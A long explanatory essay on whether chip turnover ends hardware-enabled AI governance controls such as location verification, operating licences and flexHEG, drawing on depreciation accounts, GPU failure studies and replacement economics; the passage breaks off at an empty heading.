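# Does replacing AI accelerators end the controls built into them?

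## The argument that chip turnover ends a control

An AI accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic for training and running AI models. Familiar examples are Nvidia's data-center GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). Developers of the most capable models use accelerators in large numbers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a developer training on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Accelerators come in generations, and the chips in each generation share an architecture. Nvidia's generations run from Ampere (the A100 chip) through Hopper (the H100) to Blackwell and Rubin, and owners keep replacing older chips with newer ones.

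A chip control is any mechanism in or attached to an accelerator that lets someone other than its operator verify or restrict its use. Governments are interested in chips because they are physical objects that can't be copied the way data and algorithms can, and because a few companies dominate the supply. O'Gara and colleagues cite a figure that high-end data-center AI chips were less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule about them need not affect much else. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, proponents of the Chip Security Act, a US bill on location verification, also argue that its scope is narrow.

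Critics and some designers of these controls worry that a control will outlast the danger that justified it. One answer is that owners replace accelerators within a few years, so a control survives only if somebody builds it into the next generation too. How good this answer is depends largely on what the control does and where it is located.

### What the proposed controls do

Location verification is the simplest of these controls. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a version in which a server at a known place exchanges a short signal with the chip. No signal travels faster than light, so the round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be. A round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,500 kilometres of the server, and an owner who adds delay only makes the chip look farther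 away. The chip has to sign its reply with a secret key, since otherwise another machine closer to the server could answer in its place. A signed statement of this kind, about a chip's identity, firmware or settings, is called an attestation. The location is coarse but typically precise enough to show which country the chip is in. A stricter variant shuts the chip down when the check fails. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, proposes that governments require always-on location mechanisms of this stricter kind in the next generation of AI chips.

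An operating licence is a signed digital permission without which the chip will not run, or will not run certain jobs. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the licence expires on a set date. In the version that CNAS calls offline licensing, the chip uses up the licence as it works, then slows down or stops. In both versions, the authority turns a chip off by not renewing the licence. Petrie and colleagues argue that no other remote off-switch is reliable, because the owner controls which messages reach the chip and could block a stop command. The method is still crude, and *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) objects that a complete shutdown also disrupts every other job on the same system.

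Usage reporting leaves the chip running and produces a signed record of what it did. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), drawing on an analysis from the think tank RAND, notes that the H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory traffic and power, which its maker could adapt. If three chips contribute X, Y and Z operations to a model, software can combine their records so that the owner reveals only the total, X + Y + Z, or only that the total is under some limit.

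The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which Petrie and colleagues set out in the first volume of a three-part report for ARIA, a British research funding agency. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds the accelerator, its memory and a "guarantee processor", a small general-purpose computer that can access everything going in or out of the accelerator and sign, encrypt or block it. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the device wipes its secret keys, and it can also permanently disable the accelerator by blowing many microscopic fuses. The rules are software, and the power to change them might belong to the chip's owner or to a group of states whose signatures each change would require. To keep devices current, the guarantee processor could block any accelerator that has not had a firmware update in, say, three months.

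An owner can also use a flexHEG only to prove things to others, with no rule in force. The sources on the design describe no flexHEG in commercial use. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, an interim report (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), mentions work on a prototype from off-the-shelf parts at under $5,000 a unit, and acknowledges that the prototype would not fully meet the report's security requirements.

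### Silicon, firmware, or something outside the chip

Replacing an accelerator affects a control differently depending on whether the control is in the silicon, in the firmware, or outside the chip.

Integrated hardware is the case that the turnover argument fits. The control is part of the chip's circuits, so one built into an H100 stays in that H100. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the second volume of the ARIA report, rate integrated hardware as the most secure option but also the slowest. It requires substantial help from the chip's maker and probably years of preparation for each type of accelerator, and it can't be added to existing chips.

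Firmware is the low-level code that runs on the device. Chips with a feature called Secure Boot load only firmware that carries the manufacturer's cryptographic signature. Rollback protection, where present, also blocks older versions, so an owner cannot go back to the firmware from before the control. Petrie and Aarne think a manufacturer might be able to retrofit a control to existing accelerators by writing firmware that needs occasional authorization from the manufacturer or a regulator. But the manufacturer could also remove that check with another update while the chip still has years of use left, or load much the same check onto the next generation, so a control can last for less or more time than the chips it was first installed on.

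Other controls sit outside the chip, such as the servers that time location signals, the office that issues licences, and a cloud provider's contract with its customers. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a scheme that includes narrow-purpose verification hardware in the data center. When the operator replaces the accelerators, the contract stays in force and the verification hardware may stay in place. It is less clear whether retrofitted hardware would outlast the accelerators. Petrie and Aarne suggest, as one option, replacing the network interface controller, which connects an accelerator to the others, with a version that also serves as the guarantee processor. They would like such parts to work with several types of accelerator. A part that did could stay in use after the accelerator is replaced, or it could be scrapped with the accelerator if the operator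 replaces the whole server.

Most real proposals rely on more than one of these places, which is a problem for the argument. A location check, for example, needs a key in the chip and a server somewhere else. CNAS points out that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already have many of the features that such controls need, and that companies use them for ordinary purposes such as confirming that nobody has tampered with a machine's software. If makers would put a signing key in the next generation anyway, the replacement chip will have one too. The server and the rule about who must answer it, which turn the key into a control, are outside the chip, so replacing the chip does not remove them.

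### Why a temporary control might stay

A power or control has a sunset if it ends at a set time or event unless someone renews it. For example, a statute may lapse after five years unless the legislature votes to extend it. The fear about chips is that a government or group of governments will install a control in an emergency, and that no sunset, written or unwritten, will ever take effect.

Part of the reason is that the mechanism is hard to build but easy to put to new uses. Petrie and colleagues concede that whoever sets the rules could very cheaply exert great power over how people use the devices. Their 2024 interim report warns that compulsory updates could become a ratchet for arbitrarily intrusive rules. It proposed letting every chip fall back on a permanently approved minimal ruleset, such as one that only caps how many chips may work together. By 2025 the same group thought this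 fallback would be very hard to build into early versions. They were also doubtful about writing limits on future rules into the device, because even if engineers could do it, they saw little guarantee that the people with the power to set the rules would choose to limit themselves.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the third volume, describe a possible emergency in which a major AI incident convinces governments that the risk is real but leaves its size unknown. Governments immediately ban all computing jobs above some moderate size on the new chips, then add exceptions as they learn more. Under the volume's basic scheme, every approver has to sign every rule change, so a single holdout could block the exceptions and keep the emergency settings in place.

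The expiry dates in these designs do not end the controls. When flexHEG firmware or an operating licence lapses, the chip stops working and the control remains. Aarne and Petrie would let some fraction of the approvers extend the current firmware, to prevent one state from holding everyone's chips hostage, but an extension keeps the existing rules in force as well as the chips running. The closest thing to a sunset clause is what Petrie and colleagues call a binding commitment, in which an owner locks its own chips into a set of rules for a fixed period and regains free use of them at the end. They suggest that participants promise to renew well before the period ends, so that others get some warning if one of them plans to quit.

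These are the designers' worries about a device that nobody has deployed, so they are not evidence that chip controls persist. CNAS cites a real precedent, the US National Security Agency's Clipper chip, which had a built-in back door for officials, but uses it as a warning about bad design, not about how long controls last.

### The argument in four steps

Against this fear, the case from chip turnover goes as follows.

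1. A control cannot leave the chip it came with.
2. Chips leave service within a few years.
3. A new chip has the control only if someone decides to put it there.
4. So people decide at each new generation whether the control persists.

This argument is assembled from premises that appear separately in the literature on hardware governance, mostly in passing and for other purposes. Aarne and Petrie come closest to making the whole argument, in a discussion of treaties. They say that no state could rewrite a shared flexHEG ruleset on its own, but that a state that makes its own chips could gradually leave the agreement by going back to producing chips without flexHEG, and no update mechanism could stop it. Petrie and colleagues conclude that even an agreement with enforced rules "could not bind all participants permanently". CNAS supports premise 1 in a different way. It recommends limits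 that an exporter can update later, to avoid locking in one approach for a whole generation of hardware, which makes sense only if a hard-wired choice lasts about as long as the generation does.

Aarne and Petrie treat the production of new chips without the control as a loophole in the treaty. For someone who fears a permanent control, that loophole is a safeguard, and it has an advantage over a sunset clause because it doesn't depend on the people they distrust. A sunset clause works only if the legislature lets the power lapse and officials respect the lapse. If the control is in hardware, it may also depend on whoever holds the signing keys to release the chips. With turnover, the control is removed along with the old chip, and nobody has to switch it off. A control built into the silicon also disappears if nobody works to keep it, because adding it to new designs takes more engineering.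 Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that it would take one to four years to add flexHEG changes to all the leading accelerator designs.

Even in its strongest form, the argument can fail at each premise. People tend to grant premise 2 too quickly. Petrie and Aarne, using work by the research institute Epoch AI, estimate that an old generation of chips stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one launches, but a chip no longer used for frontier development can still do less demanding work with its control intact. "What depreciation schedules say about chip life" and "When accelerators are actually switched off" check the premise against company accounts and operating practice. "How fast a discontinued control fades from the installed base" converts the answer into a rate for all working chips.

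Premise 1 is true of controls in silicon, partly true of controls in firmware, and false of controls in contracts. "Where old accelerators go, and what happens to their controls" considers how the premise applies to resold chips, whose controls may no longer interest the party that maintained them.

The argument depends most on premise 3, which can fail in two ways. Engineers may copy a security block from one design into the next without anyone making a decision (see "How designs and standards carry a control into the next generation"). Or a legislature may decide once for all future chips, so that no new decision is needed at each generation (see "Laws and contracts that decide what new chips must include"). Even if all three premises hold, step 4 is only that turnover gives opponents a regular chance to end a control, which is weaker than the claim that turnover ends it. The same officials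 could renew the control every time for the same reasons, and from the outside it would look much like a permanent one.

Aarne and Petrie's exit is open to states that can produce chips, and they note that no single state has a full domestic supply chain for frontier ones. A data-center operator or a small country has to buy what the few suppliers sell. After replacing their chips, these buyers no longer need to trust whoever holds the keys to the old ones, but they still depend on whoever designs and regulates the new ones.

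## What depreciation schedules say about chip life

A company that buys an accelerator records the price as a cost spread over the years it expects to use the chip. Accountants call each year's share depreciation, and the number of years is the chip's booked life. Listed companies publish the booked lives of their servers, so their accounts are an obvious place to check whether accelerators leave service within a few years.

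The large cloud companies generally use straight-line depreciation, which charges the same amount every year. *Lifespan of AI Chips* (Kshirsagar, 2025) gives the price of an Nvidia H100 as roughly $30,000. An owner who depreciates a $30,000 chip over six years charges $5,000 a year, and one who depreciates it over three years charges $10,000. After four years, the chip's book value is $10,000 on the six-year schedule and zero on the three-year schedule. The chip is the same under either schedule, and it may be running the same jobs under the same controls.

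### The lives that companies use

Many large technology companies lengthened the period over which they depreciate their servers between 2020 and 2024. In 2025, their changes to that period no longer all went in the same direction, according to The National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025).

| Company | Assets | Change in booked life | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Servers and network equipment | 4 to 6 years | July 2022 |
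| Alphabet | Data-center equipment | Longer by "a year or two" | 2023 |
| Amazon | Servers | 5 to 6 years | January 2024 |
| Amazon | Some servers and networking equipment | 6 to 5 years | January 2025 |
| Meta | Servers | Raised to 5.5 years | 2025 |
| Amazon | Heavy equipment | 10 years to a range of 10 to 13 | January 2025 |
| Microsoft | Data centers and offices | 15 to 25 years | July 2026 |

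Microsoft attributed the 2022 change mostly to software. Hudson Labs, which compiles company filings, quotes Microsoft as crediting investments in software that let it run its equipment more efficiently, along with advances in technology. Its executives were still giving this explanation in January 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft has already contracted GPUs to balance costs*. The company expected both its GPUs and its servers to last six years, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, credited software that keeps even the latest models running across the whole fleet. However, Hudson Labs gives the range in Microsoft's accounts as two to six years for fiscal 2026, so some of the equipment has a booked life much shorter than six years.

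Alphabet was able to raise its 2023 earnings guidance by $3 billion because it assumed its machines would last a year or two longer, according to the writer Bryce Elder, quoted in *Mind The GAAP Again* (2026), a DSHR's Blog post on data-center accounting. Alphabet had already spent the cash on the machines, so the change affected only when it recorded the expense.

The cut at Amazon is the best evidence in these accounts that AI is shortening the lives of machines. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025 attribute the cut to the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI, and put the extra depreciation that year at $1.4 billion. Citing the same reason, Amazon also decided in late 2024 to retire some servers and networking equipment early, and recorded about $920 million in accelerated depreciation and related charges in a single quarter (Amazon, 2025).

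But Amazon does not say whether either group of machines consisted of accelerators. Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* shows the effect of the shorter lives growing from $217 million in the first quarter of 2025 to $392 million in the third. That growth fits equipment Amazon was buying quickly, as accelerators would be, but Amazon was buying a lot of equipment of every kind. The early retirements are even harder to interpret, because Amazon could have given the same explanation if it were retiring ordinary servers to make room for AI machines.

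Meta lengthened its useful-life estimate in the same year that Amazon shortened one of its own. The National Law Review explains that both can be right under US accounting rules, because an estimate should reflect how a company expects to use its own assets, and workloads, cooling and data-center design differ. The revised estimates were also close, at five years for some of Amazon's machines and 5.5 years for Meta's. DSHR's Blog reports that Morgan Stanley assumed a similar life of up to six years for GPUs when it forecast more than $680 billion of depreciation over four years at Microsoft, Oracle, Meta and Alphabet.

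If these estimates are roughly right, "a few years" in the turnover argument means five or six. DSHR's Blog notes that Nvidia now unveils a new AI chip every year instead of every couple of years. At that pace, if an operator installs a chip at launch and runs it for six years, Nvidia will unveil five newer models before that chip is retired.

### Burry's claim and Nvidia's reply

In November 2025 Michael Burry, the investor known from *The Big Short*, argued that the booked lives were far too long. According to The National Law Review, he put the hardware's real economic life at two to three years. He estimated that if the major cloud providers shortened their schedules to match, it could cut their reported earnings for 2026 to 2028 by more than $176 billion in total. Nvidia replied in a memo, reported by CNBC, that its customers use four to six years because they observe the chips lasting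 and staying useful that long.

The $176 billion follows from Burry's assumption about chip life, so it can't be evidence for that assumption. It also depends on timing, because a long booked life raises reported profits while a company is building up its fleet, and the advantage disappears if purchases level off. Suppose a company buys one $30,000 chip every January. With six-year lives, it records depreciation of $5,000 in the first year, $10,000 in the second and $15,000 in the third. With three-year lives, it records $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000. By the sixth year, it is depreciating either six chips at $5,000 each or three at $10,000 each, which is $30,000 either way. Kshirsagar, who makes a similar criticism, says the advantage lasts roughly three to six years. The three years Burry's estimate covers fall in the middle of a building boom, when the choice of schedule matters most.

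Kshirsagar's own estimate of chip life is even shorter, at one to three years. He cites both physical wear and the speed at which better chips arrive, but he also says that he may be wrong and invites corrections. (The evidence on wear belongs to "When accelerators are actually switched off".)

Much of the dispute is about the word "useful". Nvidia points to chips that customers still use. Burry replies, in a passage quoted by DSHR's Blog, that this "confuses physical utilization with value creation". He says airlines keep old planes for the Thanksgiving rush and barely make money on them. This is a fair point about earnings, but it doesn't support the hope that turnover will end a control. That would require the old chips to be switched off, and Burry is describing unprofitable chips that are still running.

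So Burry could be right about the accounts without supporting the turnover argument. The economic life he describes would matter to that argument only if owners promptly switched off chips that no longer earned enough to pay for their replacement, and in his own example they keep running them.

Nvidia's statements are also weak evidence of how long a Hopper chip runs. In March 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that once Blackwell was shipping in volume "you couldn't give Hoppers away", but he was promoting Blackwell at the time. By November Nvidia was defending the accounting of customers who had bought Hopper.

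The shortage of new chips is a better reason to doubt that old ones will stay in use as long as they do today. DSHR's Blog argues that older hardware still makes money because buyers can't get enough new hardware, and that it will lose its value once the shortage eases. In July 2026, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts that demand still exceeded supply. Nvidia is therefore relying on customers' observations from unusually good years for old chips.

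### What the accounts leave out

Burry calls extending useful lives in the accounts one of the more common frauds of the modern era. The National Law Review disagrees because accounting rules treat a new useful life as a change of estimate. Managers may make such a change when they have new information, but they must be able to support it to auditors. Companies also disclose the uncertainty. For example, Microsoft (2026) lists useful lives in its annual report among the estimates that may differ from what happens.

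Managers do have a motive to overestimate chip life, since longer depreciation schedules raise profits during a boom. The schedule might also influence when a chip is retired. An owner who scraps the $30,000 accelerator after four years has nothing left to write off under the three-year schedule, but $10,000 under the six-year one. The write-off takes no new cash, but a manager who has to explain it to shareholders may prefer to keep the chip running.

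Companies do not publish a separate depreciation period for accelerators. Amazon's annual report for 2025 (Amazon, 2026) gives "five to six years" for servers and networking equipment together, a category that includes AI machines, the computers that host ordinary websites, and the switches that connect them. At the end of 2025 this equipment had an original cost of $172.5 billion, up from $113.2 billion a year earlier. The published total does not show what share was accelerators, or how many of them had a five-year schedule. Microsoft's range of two to six years does not separate out accelerators either.

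Amazon's totals also include the original cost of assets it has already depreciated to zero, so a zero book value doesn't by itself mean that a machine has been removed. Amazon doesn't report how many of these assets are servers, or how many of those servers still run.

An owner deciding whether to keep an old chip running has little reason to look at its book value, because the purchase price is already spent. Suppose an accelerator in its fifth year can still earn $4,000 a year, and its power, cooling and space cost $1,500. Keeping it on nets $2,500 a year, whether its book value is $10,000 or zero. The answer could change if a newer chip would earn more from the same power and space. CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* quotes Hood as saying that for the past few years Microsoft had been short of space and power more than chips. An operator in that position has a reason, unrelated to depreciation,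 to replace a chip that still covers its running costs.

Depreciation also continues whether or not anyone buys a replacement. Hood said in July 2026 that Microsoft could slow its purchases of processors if demand changed. The existing chips would still depreciate on the same schedule, but they might stay in the data center longer because no new ones were arriving, or sit idle because customers no longer needed them. The turnover argument depends on chips actually being replaced or retired, which the depreciation schedule doesn't show.

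A company begins to depreciate equipment when it puts it into service, so a chip waiting for an unfinished building is not yet depreciating. If a manufacturer makes a chip in 2026 and the owner puts it into service in 2027, a six-year schedule runs to 2033. Someone who counts the six years from the date of the law or design that put a control into the chip will expect the control to disappear too early.

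The depreciation period a company sets for a chip reflects how long that company expects to use it. If the company sells the chip after four years, the chip leaves the company's accounts but can keep running in the buyer's data center.

Customer contracts are slightly better evidence of planned use than the accounts. Computer Weekly quotes Hood as saying that a lot of the GPUs Microsoft was buying were "already contracted for most of their useful life". If Microsoft means the six years it gives elsewhere, customers have committed to pay for several years of computing, and Microsoft has a reason to keep suitable machines running for that long. It is less clear that the contracts tie customers to particular chips, because a provider that sells computing capacity may be able to supply it with newer hardware.

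### Buildings outlast the chips inside them

Data center buildings have much longer booked lives than the equipment in their racks, and at Microsoft the gap has just widened. On its July 2026 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) announced that it was raising the booked life of its data centers and offices from 15 to 25 years, starting with the fiscal year that began that month. Hood cited the company's operating history and how it expected to use the buildings. On the same call, she called processors, both CPUs and GPUs, "short-lived assets". Such assets accounted for roughly two-thirds of the quarter's $41 billion in capital spending.

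Amazon's accounts include heavy equipment that is expected to last longer than servers but not as long as buildings. Amazon depreciates buildings over as long as 40 years and heavy equipment, most of which supports its warehouses and data centers, over ten to thirteen. In January 2025, it raised the estimated life of some of this equipment to thirteen years and shortened its estimate for some servers, which were going out of date faster.

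A control attached to the site, such as verification hardware or a lease clause requiring access for inspectors, could therefore outlast many chips. If the building stands for 25 years and each set of chips lasts six, the control would cover four full sets and the start of a fifth. If chips instead last two to three years, as Burry estimates, it would cover eight to twelve sets.

There is as much reason to doubt the 25-year figure as the six-year one. Microsoft's new figure covers offices as well as data centers, and adopting it had the attractive effect of lowering the company's reported capital expenditure. A lease is broadly a finance lease when the tenant uses or pays for substantially all of the asset over its life. Once Microsoft assumed that buildings last longer, more of its future leases would fail that test and count as operating leases, which it leaves out of capital expenditure.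 CNA's *Microsoft cloud forecast beats estimates as cash keeps flowing from AI* (2026) reports that Microsoft's capital expenditure forecast for calendar 2026 fell from $190 billion to $175 billion, though its actual spending plans did not change.

Real data centers may not last 25 years. The Russian technology site ServerNews cites a 2024 study by the Uptime Institute, a data-center research and certification body, that put their average working life at 11.3 years, enough for about two sets of six-year chips. DSHR's Blog dismisses even the 15 years that Morgan Stanley assumed, because the data centers now under construction probably can't house Nvidia's next major generation of racks. If that is right, operators will sometimes have to rebuild a site to install new chips, and they might discard verification hardware in the old racks or wiring. Even so, an operator who guts a building to fit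 new racks may keep renting it under the same terms. Microsoft's leases, for example, can last up to 20 years, according to CRN.

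## When accelerators are actually switched off

An owner may switch an accelerator off for good because it has broken, or because a newer chip would earn more from the same electricity. Developers have usually stopped training their largest models on it before then. Published estimates of chip life range from one year to more than eight, partly because some measure the time until a chip breaks and others measure the time until it is no longer used for its most demanding work. A control built into the silicon stays in the chip until the chip is switched off for good.

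### How often accelerators break

The shortest widely circulated estimate is that a data-center GPU lasts one or two years, or three at most. Shilov reported it in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, a Tom's Hardware article, and attributed it to a principal generative-AI architect at Alphabet, Google's parent company. According to the architect, GPUs wear out this quickly because cloud providers run them at 60% to 70% utilization. Shilov could not verify the architect's identity but thought the claim had merit, because a modern data-center GPU gives off 700 watts or more of heat, which puts a lot of stress on a small piece of silicon.

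Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces the claim from Tom's Hardware to a tweet by Tech Fund, an anonymous investor quoting the architect, who is also anonymous. The tweet contained a screenshot of what looks like an interview. Tech Fund had credited similar screenshots to Tegus, a company that pays industry insiders hundreds of dollars an hour to answer technical questions, so Goedecke suspects this interview came from Tegus too. People who sell their expertise this way have a reason to sound confident. Goedecke also doubts that someone who knew how fast Google's GPUs fail would have offered a rough guess instead of the real number.

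The architect's statement was less precise than the headline. After constant high utilization for a year or two, the architect said, "I think the lifespan will be three years at most". The "year or two" is how long the owner runs the GPU at high utilization, and it may have become a lifespan of one to two years in the retelling.

Others who expect accelerators to have short lives also point to heat. In AFP's *AI's $400 bn problem* (2025), Gil Luria of the financial firm D.A. Davidson says AI processors fail more often than they used to, and some run so hot they burn out. He may well be right, but we can't tell from this how many still work after three or six years.

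Researchers have measured GPU lifetimes on Titan, a supercomputer that ran at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States from 2012 to 2019 and got most of its computing power from 18,688 GPUs. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) covers the machine's six productive years, or more than 100,000 years of combined GPU operation. The serial numbers, locations and failures came from inventory runs and event logs, according to *The Use of Variational Inference for Lifetime Data with Spatial Correlations* (2025), which reuses the data.

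*Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes two kinds of failure that could lead engineers to replace a GPU. In an "off the bus" failure, the main processor loses its connection to the GPU. In a double-bit error, two bits flip in the GPU's memory, and the hardware can detect the error but not correct it.

Most of Titan's GPUs had not failed in either way when the record ended, so a simple average of the failure times would greatly underestimate how long GPUs last. Ostrouchov and colleagues therefore used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live when many are still alive at the end of a study. They counted a GPU that was still working when the lab shut Titan down as having lasted at least until that day.

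Cooling greatly affected how long the GPUs lasted. Each cabinet held three stacked cages of GPUs, and cold air came in at the bottom. Goedecke reads off a chart in the study that over 95% of the GPUs in the bottom cage survived three years. After six years, over 90% survived in the lowest positions of that cage and over 60% in the highest. He picked the bottom cage because he wanted to know how long a GPU lasts with proper cooling, so his figures cover only the best-cooled third of the machine and would overstate survival in the rest.

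*SSH-Net* (2026), a later reanalysis, confirms that GPUs in the top cage had a lower survival rate than those in the bottom cage for both kinds of failure. Its cleaned data cover 19,319 GPUs from the whole machine. The first failure was a lost connection for 1,127 of them and a memory error for 3,093, so about 22% failed in one of these ways over nearly seven years.

Titan's operators also reworked its GPUs three times, twice because of the mechanical assembly and once because of the circuit boards. According to a reader's notes on *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, a failing resistor forced them to swap GPUs in 2017, which left the machine with an old batch and a new one. *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025) uses only the old batch, to avoid large biases in its estimates. A minor part on the board, such as the resistor, can put a GPU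 out of service before its silicon wears out, and any control in the silicon is removed with it.

These results may not apply to an H100. Goedecke concedes that newer GPUs draw more power and may be less reliable, that AI data centers may cool them badly, and that running language models may be harder on them than scientific computing was. But cooling has also changed. For example, Meta uses liquid to cool the accelerators in Prometheus, its large new cluster in Ohio, according to Exame's *Com nome de titã grego, supercomputador da Meta* (2026).

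Meta reported 419 unexpected disruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s. Shilov reports that GPU faults, including faults in the links between GPUs, caused 148 of these, and GPU memory faults caused 72. Those 220 faults amount to 1.3% of the chips in 54 days, or about 9% a year if the rate stays the same. Shilov extends this to 27% over three years, but suspects the real figure would be higher because GPUs probably fail more often after their first year.

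The 9% is an extrapolation from 54 days, although AFP later reported it as a finding of Meta's study. It is also based on counting every disruption as a dead chip. A GPU that drops out of a training run may work again after a restart or a new cable, so the share that Meta had to throw away was probably lower.

On the pessimistic reading of Meta's data, 9% of chips die every year. Even at that rate, about 75% would still be working after three years (0.91³) and 57% after six (0.91⁶). The claim that chips last three years at most would therefore be wrong, unless the failure rate climbs steeply with age. The H100s in that run were too new to show whether it does.

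Meta's later figures show even more clearly that an interruption does not necessarily destroy a chip. ServerNews reports that Prometheus had about 1,000 interruptions a day for every 8,000 accelerators when Meta first deployed it. If each had destroyed an accelerator, none would have been left after eight days. Over the following year, Meta cut the number by 99%, to about 11. It did this partly by monitoring and stress-testing the connections between chips, and partly by keeping eight of the 72 accelerators in each linked group as spares that take over when another fails. A group can therefore lose several chips and keep running, so breakdowns tend to shrink a fleet gradually instead of shutting it down.

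### The end of frontier training

Epoch AI has measured how long developers keep using a chip design to train their largest models. It calls this the frontier lifespan, and counts it from the design's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. A frontier model here is one that was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. Epoch combined its databases of notable AI models and AI hardware and excluded consumer graphics cards, which left 149 frontier models and 14 chip designs.

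Some of those designs might still be used for more frontier runs, so Epoch excluded any design used to train a frontier model in the past seven months and treated the others as finished with frontier training. It chose seven months because, among designs from Nvidia's V100 onward, 95% of the gaps between successive frontier runs on the same design were no longer than that.

The five remaining designs, from the V100 on, had a median frontier lifespan of 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. Seven older designs had a median of 2.6 years, and the median for all twelve was 2.7. Epoch prefers the figure for the newer designs because they were each used to train an average of 9.3 frontier models, compared with 2.1 for the older ones, and industrial training today looks more like the newer pattern.

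Petrie and Aarne took their estimate of 2.7 to 3.9 years from Epoch's work, and the range seems to run between Epoch's medians for all designs and for newer ones. They counted from the launch of the next generation, but Epoch counts from the chip's own release, so frontier use ends earlier than their estimate suggests.

Five designs is a small sample. The lifespans are slightly too long because developers publish a model weeks or months after they finish training it. Leaving out designs that are still in frontier use makes the median too short if those designs turn out to last longest. Epoch also could not identify the hardware behind about a tenth of the frontier models, though it expects any effect to be small.

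The 3.9-year frontier lifespan also applies to a chip design, and an individual chip may spend much less time in frontier training. Nvidia made the A100 from 2020 to 2024, according to Goedecke. If the A100 had the median frontier lifespan, its use in frontier training ended around when the last ones were made, so buyers of those chips would have used them for other work from the start.

Accelerators that no longer train frontier models have plenty of other work. When Epoch counted all notable models, not only the largest, it found one design still training them 6.5 years after its release. (The median was 2.1 years, lower than for frontier models, because the wider count includes many unpopular chips that developers tried and dropped.) Training notable models is only a small part of what accelerators do. Old ones can also run finished models for customers (inference). Epoch assumes that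 nobody will train another frontier model on the A100, yet the cost of renting an A100 rose during 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

So 3.9 years is the wrong number for the turnover argument if the worry is that people will live under a permanent control. It is more useful for someone concerned only with training frontier models, because after about four years a control on an old design no longer restricts much of that training.

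### When it pays to replace a working chip

A data center that already uses all the electricity it can get has to unplug an old chip before it can plug in a new one. Large operators often describe being close to this position. In February 2026 Matt Garman, the chief executive of Amazon's cloud business AWS, named power, permits and construction time as limits on growth, according to Converge Digest's *Cisco AI Summit* (2026). At such a site, the owner has to compare what the old and new chips would earn from the same kilowatt. Replacement pays when

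new revenue − new running cost − new capital cost > old revenue − old running cost,

with every amount per kilowatt and per year. The capital cost is the price of the new chip, including the cost of borrowing the money, spread over the years the owner expects to use it. The old chip has no capital cost in this comparison because its owner has already paid for it, whatever its booked life. Here is the rule with invented figures, which could be in thousands of dollars.

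| | Revenue | Running cost | Capital cost | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old chip | 10 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| New chip | 30 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| New chip at a higher price | 30 | 3 | 22 | 5 |

If the new chip's capital cost is 18, it leaves the owner 9, compared with 7 from the old chip, so the owner replaces the old one. At 22, the new chip leaves only 5, so the owner keeps the old one even though the new one earns three times as much from the same power. At 20, the two choices leave the owner the same amount.

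The new chip earns more in this example because it does more work per watt. The size of that gain depends on the chips, and even a large gain may not justify replacement. In Goedecke's rough comparison, Nvidia's B100 uses twice the power of an A100 and does five times the work, or 2.5 times the work per kilowatt. If revenue rises in proportion, the new chip earns 25 in the example instead of 30. After running costs and a capital cost of 18, that leaves 4, so the old chip stays in use.

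A higher price for computing can make the case for replacement much stronger, even though it also makes the old chip more profitable. If customers start paying twice as much for the same work, the old chip leaves 17 and the new one 39. The owner would then keep the old chip only if new ones were unavailable or their capital cost rose above 40. A shortage of chips therefore keeps old accelerators running, but a shortage of power leads owners to replace them if they can buy new ones.

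If the price of computing halves instead, the old chip earns 2 after running costs and the new one loses 6, so owners keep the old chip. They keep running it until its revenue falls below its running cost of 3, a drop of more than 70% from the original level. After that, the owner is better off switching it off, even without a replacement.

Where power is plentiful, the owner keeps the old chip on because it earns more than it costs to run, and decides separately whether to buy new ones. The chance to sell the old chip makes replacement more attractive, but a sale does not end the chip's service life. According to *Доходность выше, чем у Bitcoin* (2026), an A100 still sells for about a quarter of its original price and an H100 for more than half.

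Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, says a company should decide whether to keep or replace a chip based on its value in use, meaning the cash it will help the business generate. Outsiders can't see that figure, so in practice they can't work out whether a chip is worth replacing. Even the owner struggles to assign earnings to one chip, because chips produce earnings together with software, data and engineers.

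Some owners have cleared out machines that could have kept working. Goedecke says that Oak Ridge could have kept Titan running but found it better to spend the money and maintenance effort on its successor, Summit. According to Exame, Meta emptied five working data centers to make room for 129,000 H100s in a single system, though the machines it removed may not have been accelerators.

Market forces retire Bitcoin mining hardware quickly. Paul Butler used historical mining data to work out how fast the machines' bitcoin output fell, according to DSHR's Blog. The first GPUs used for mining stopped producing bitcoin after about five quarters, while more recent chips made specially for mining lasted about four years.

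Bitcoin mining shows that a working chip may not stay in use. But miners compete for a fixed flow of new coins, so every faster machine that joins reduces what the existing ones produce. AI accelerators face similar pressure only if supply outruns demand. They can also be moved to less demanding work, while a chip that only mines bitcoin can't.

### What operators report

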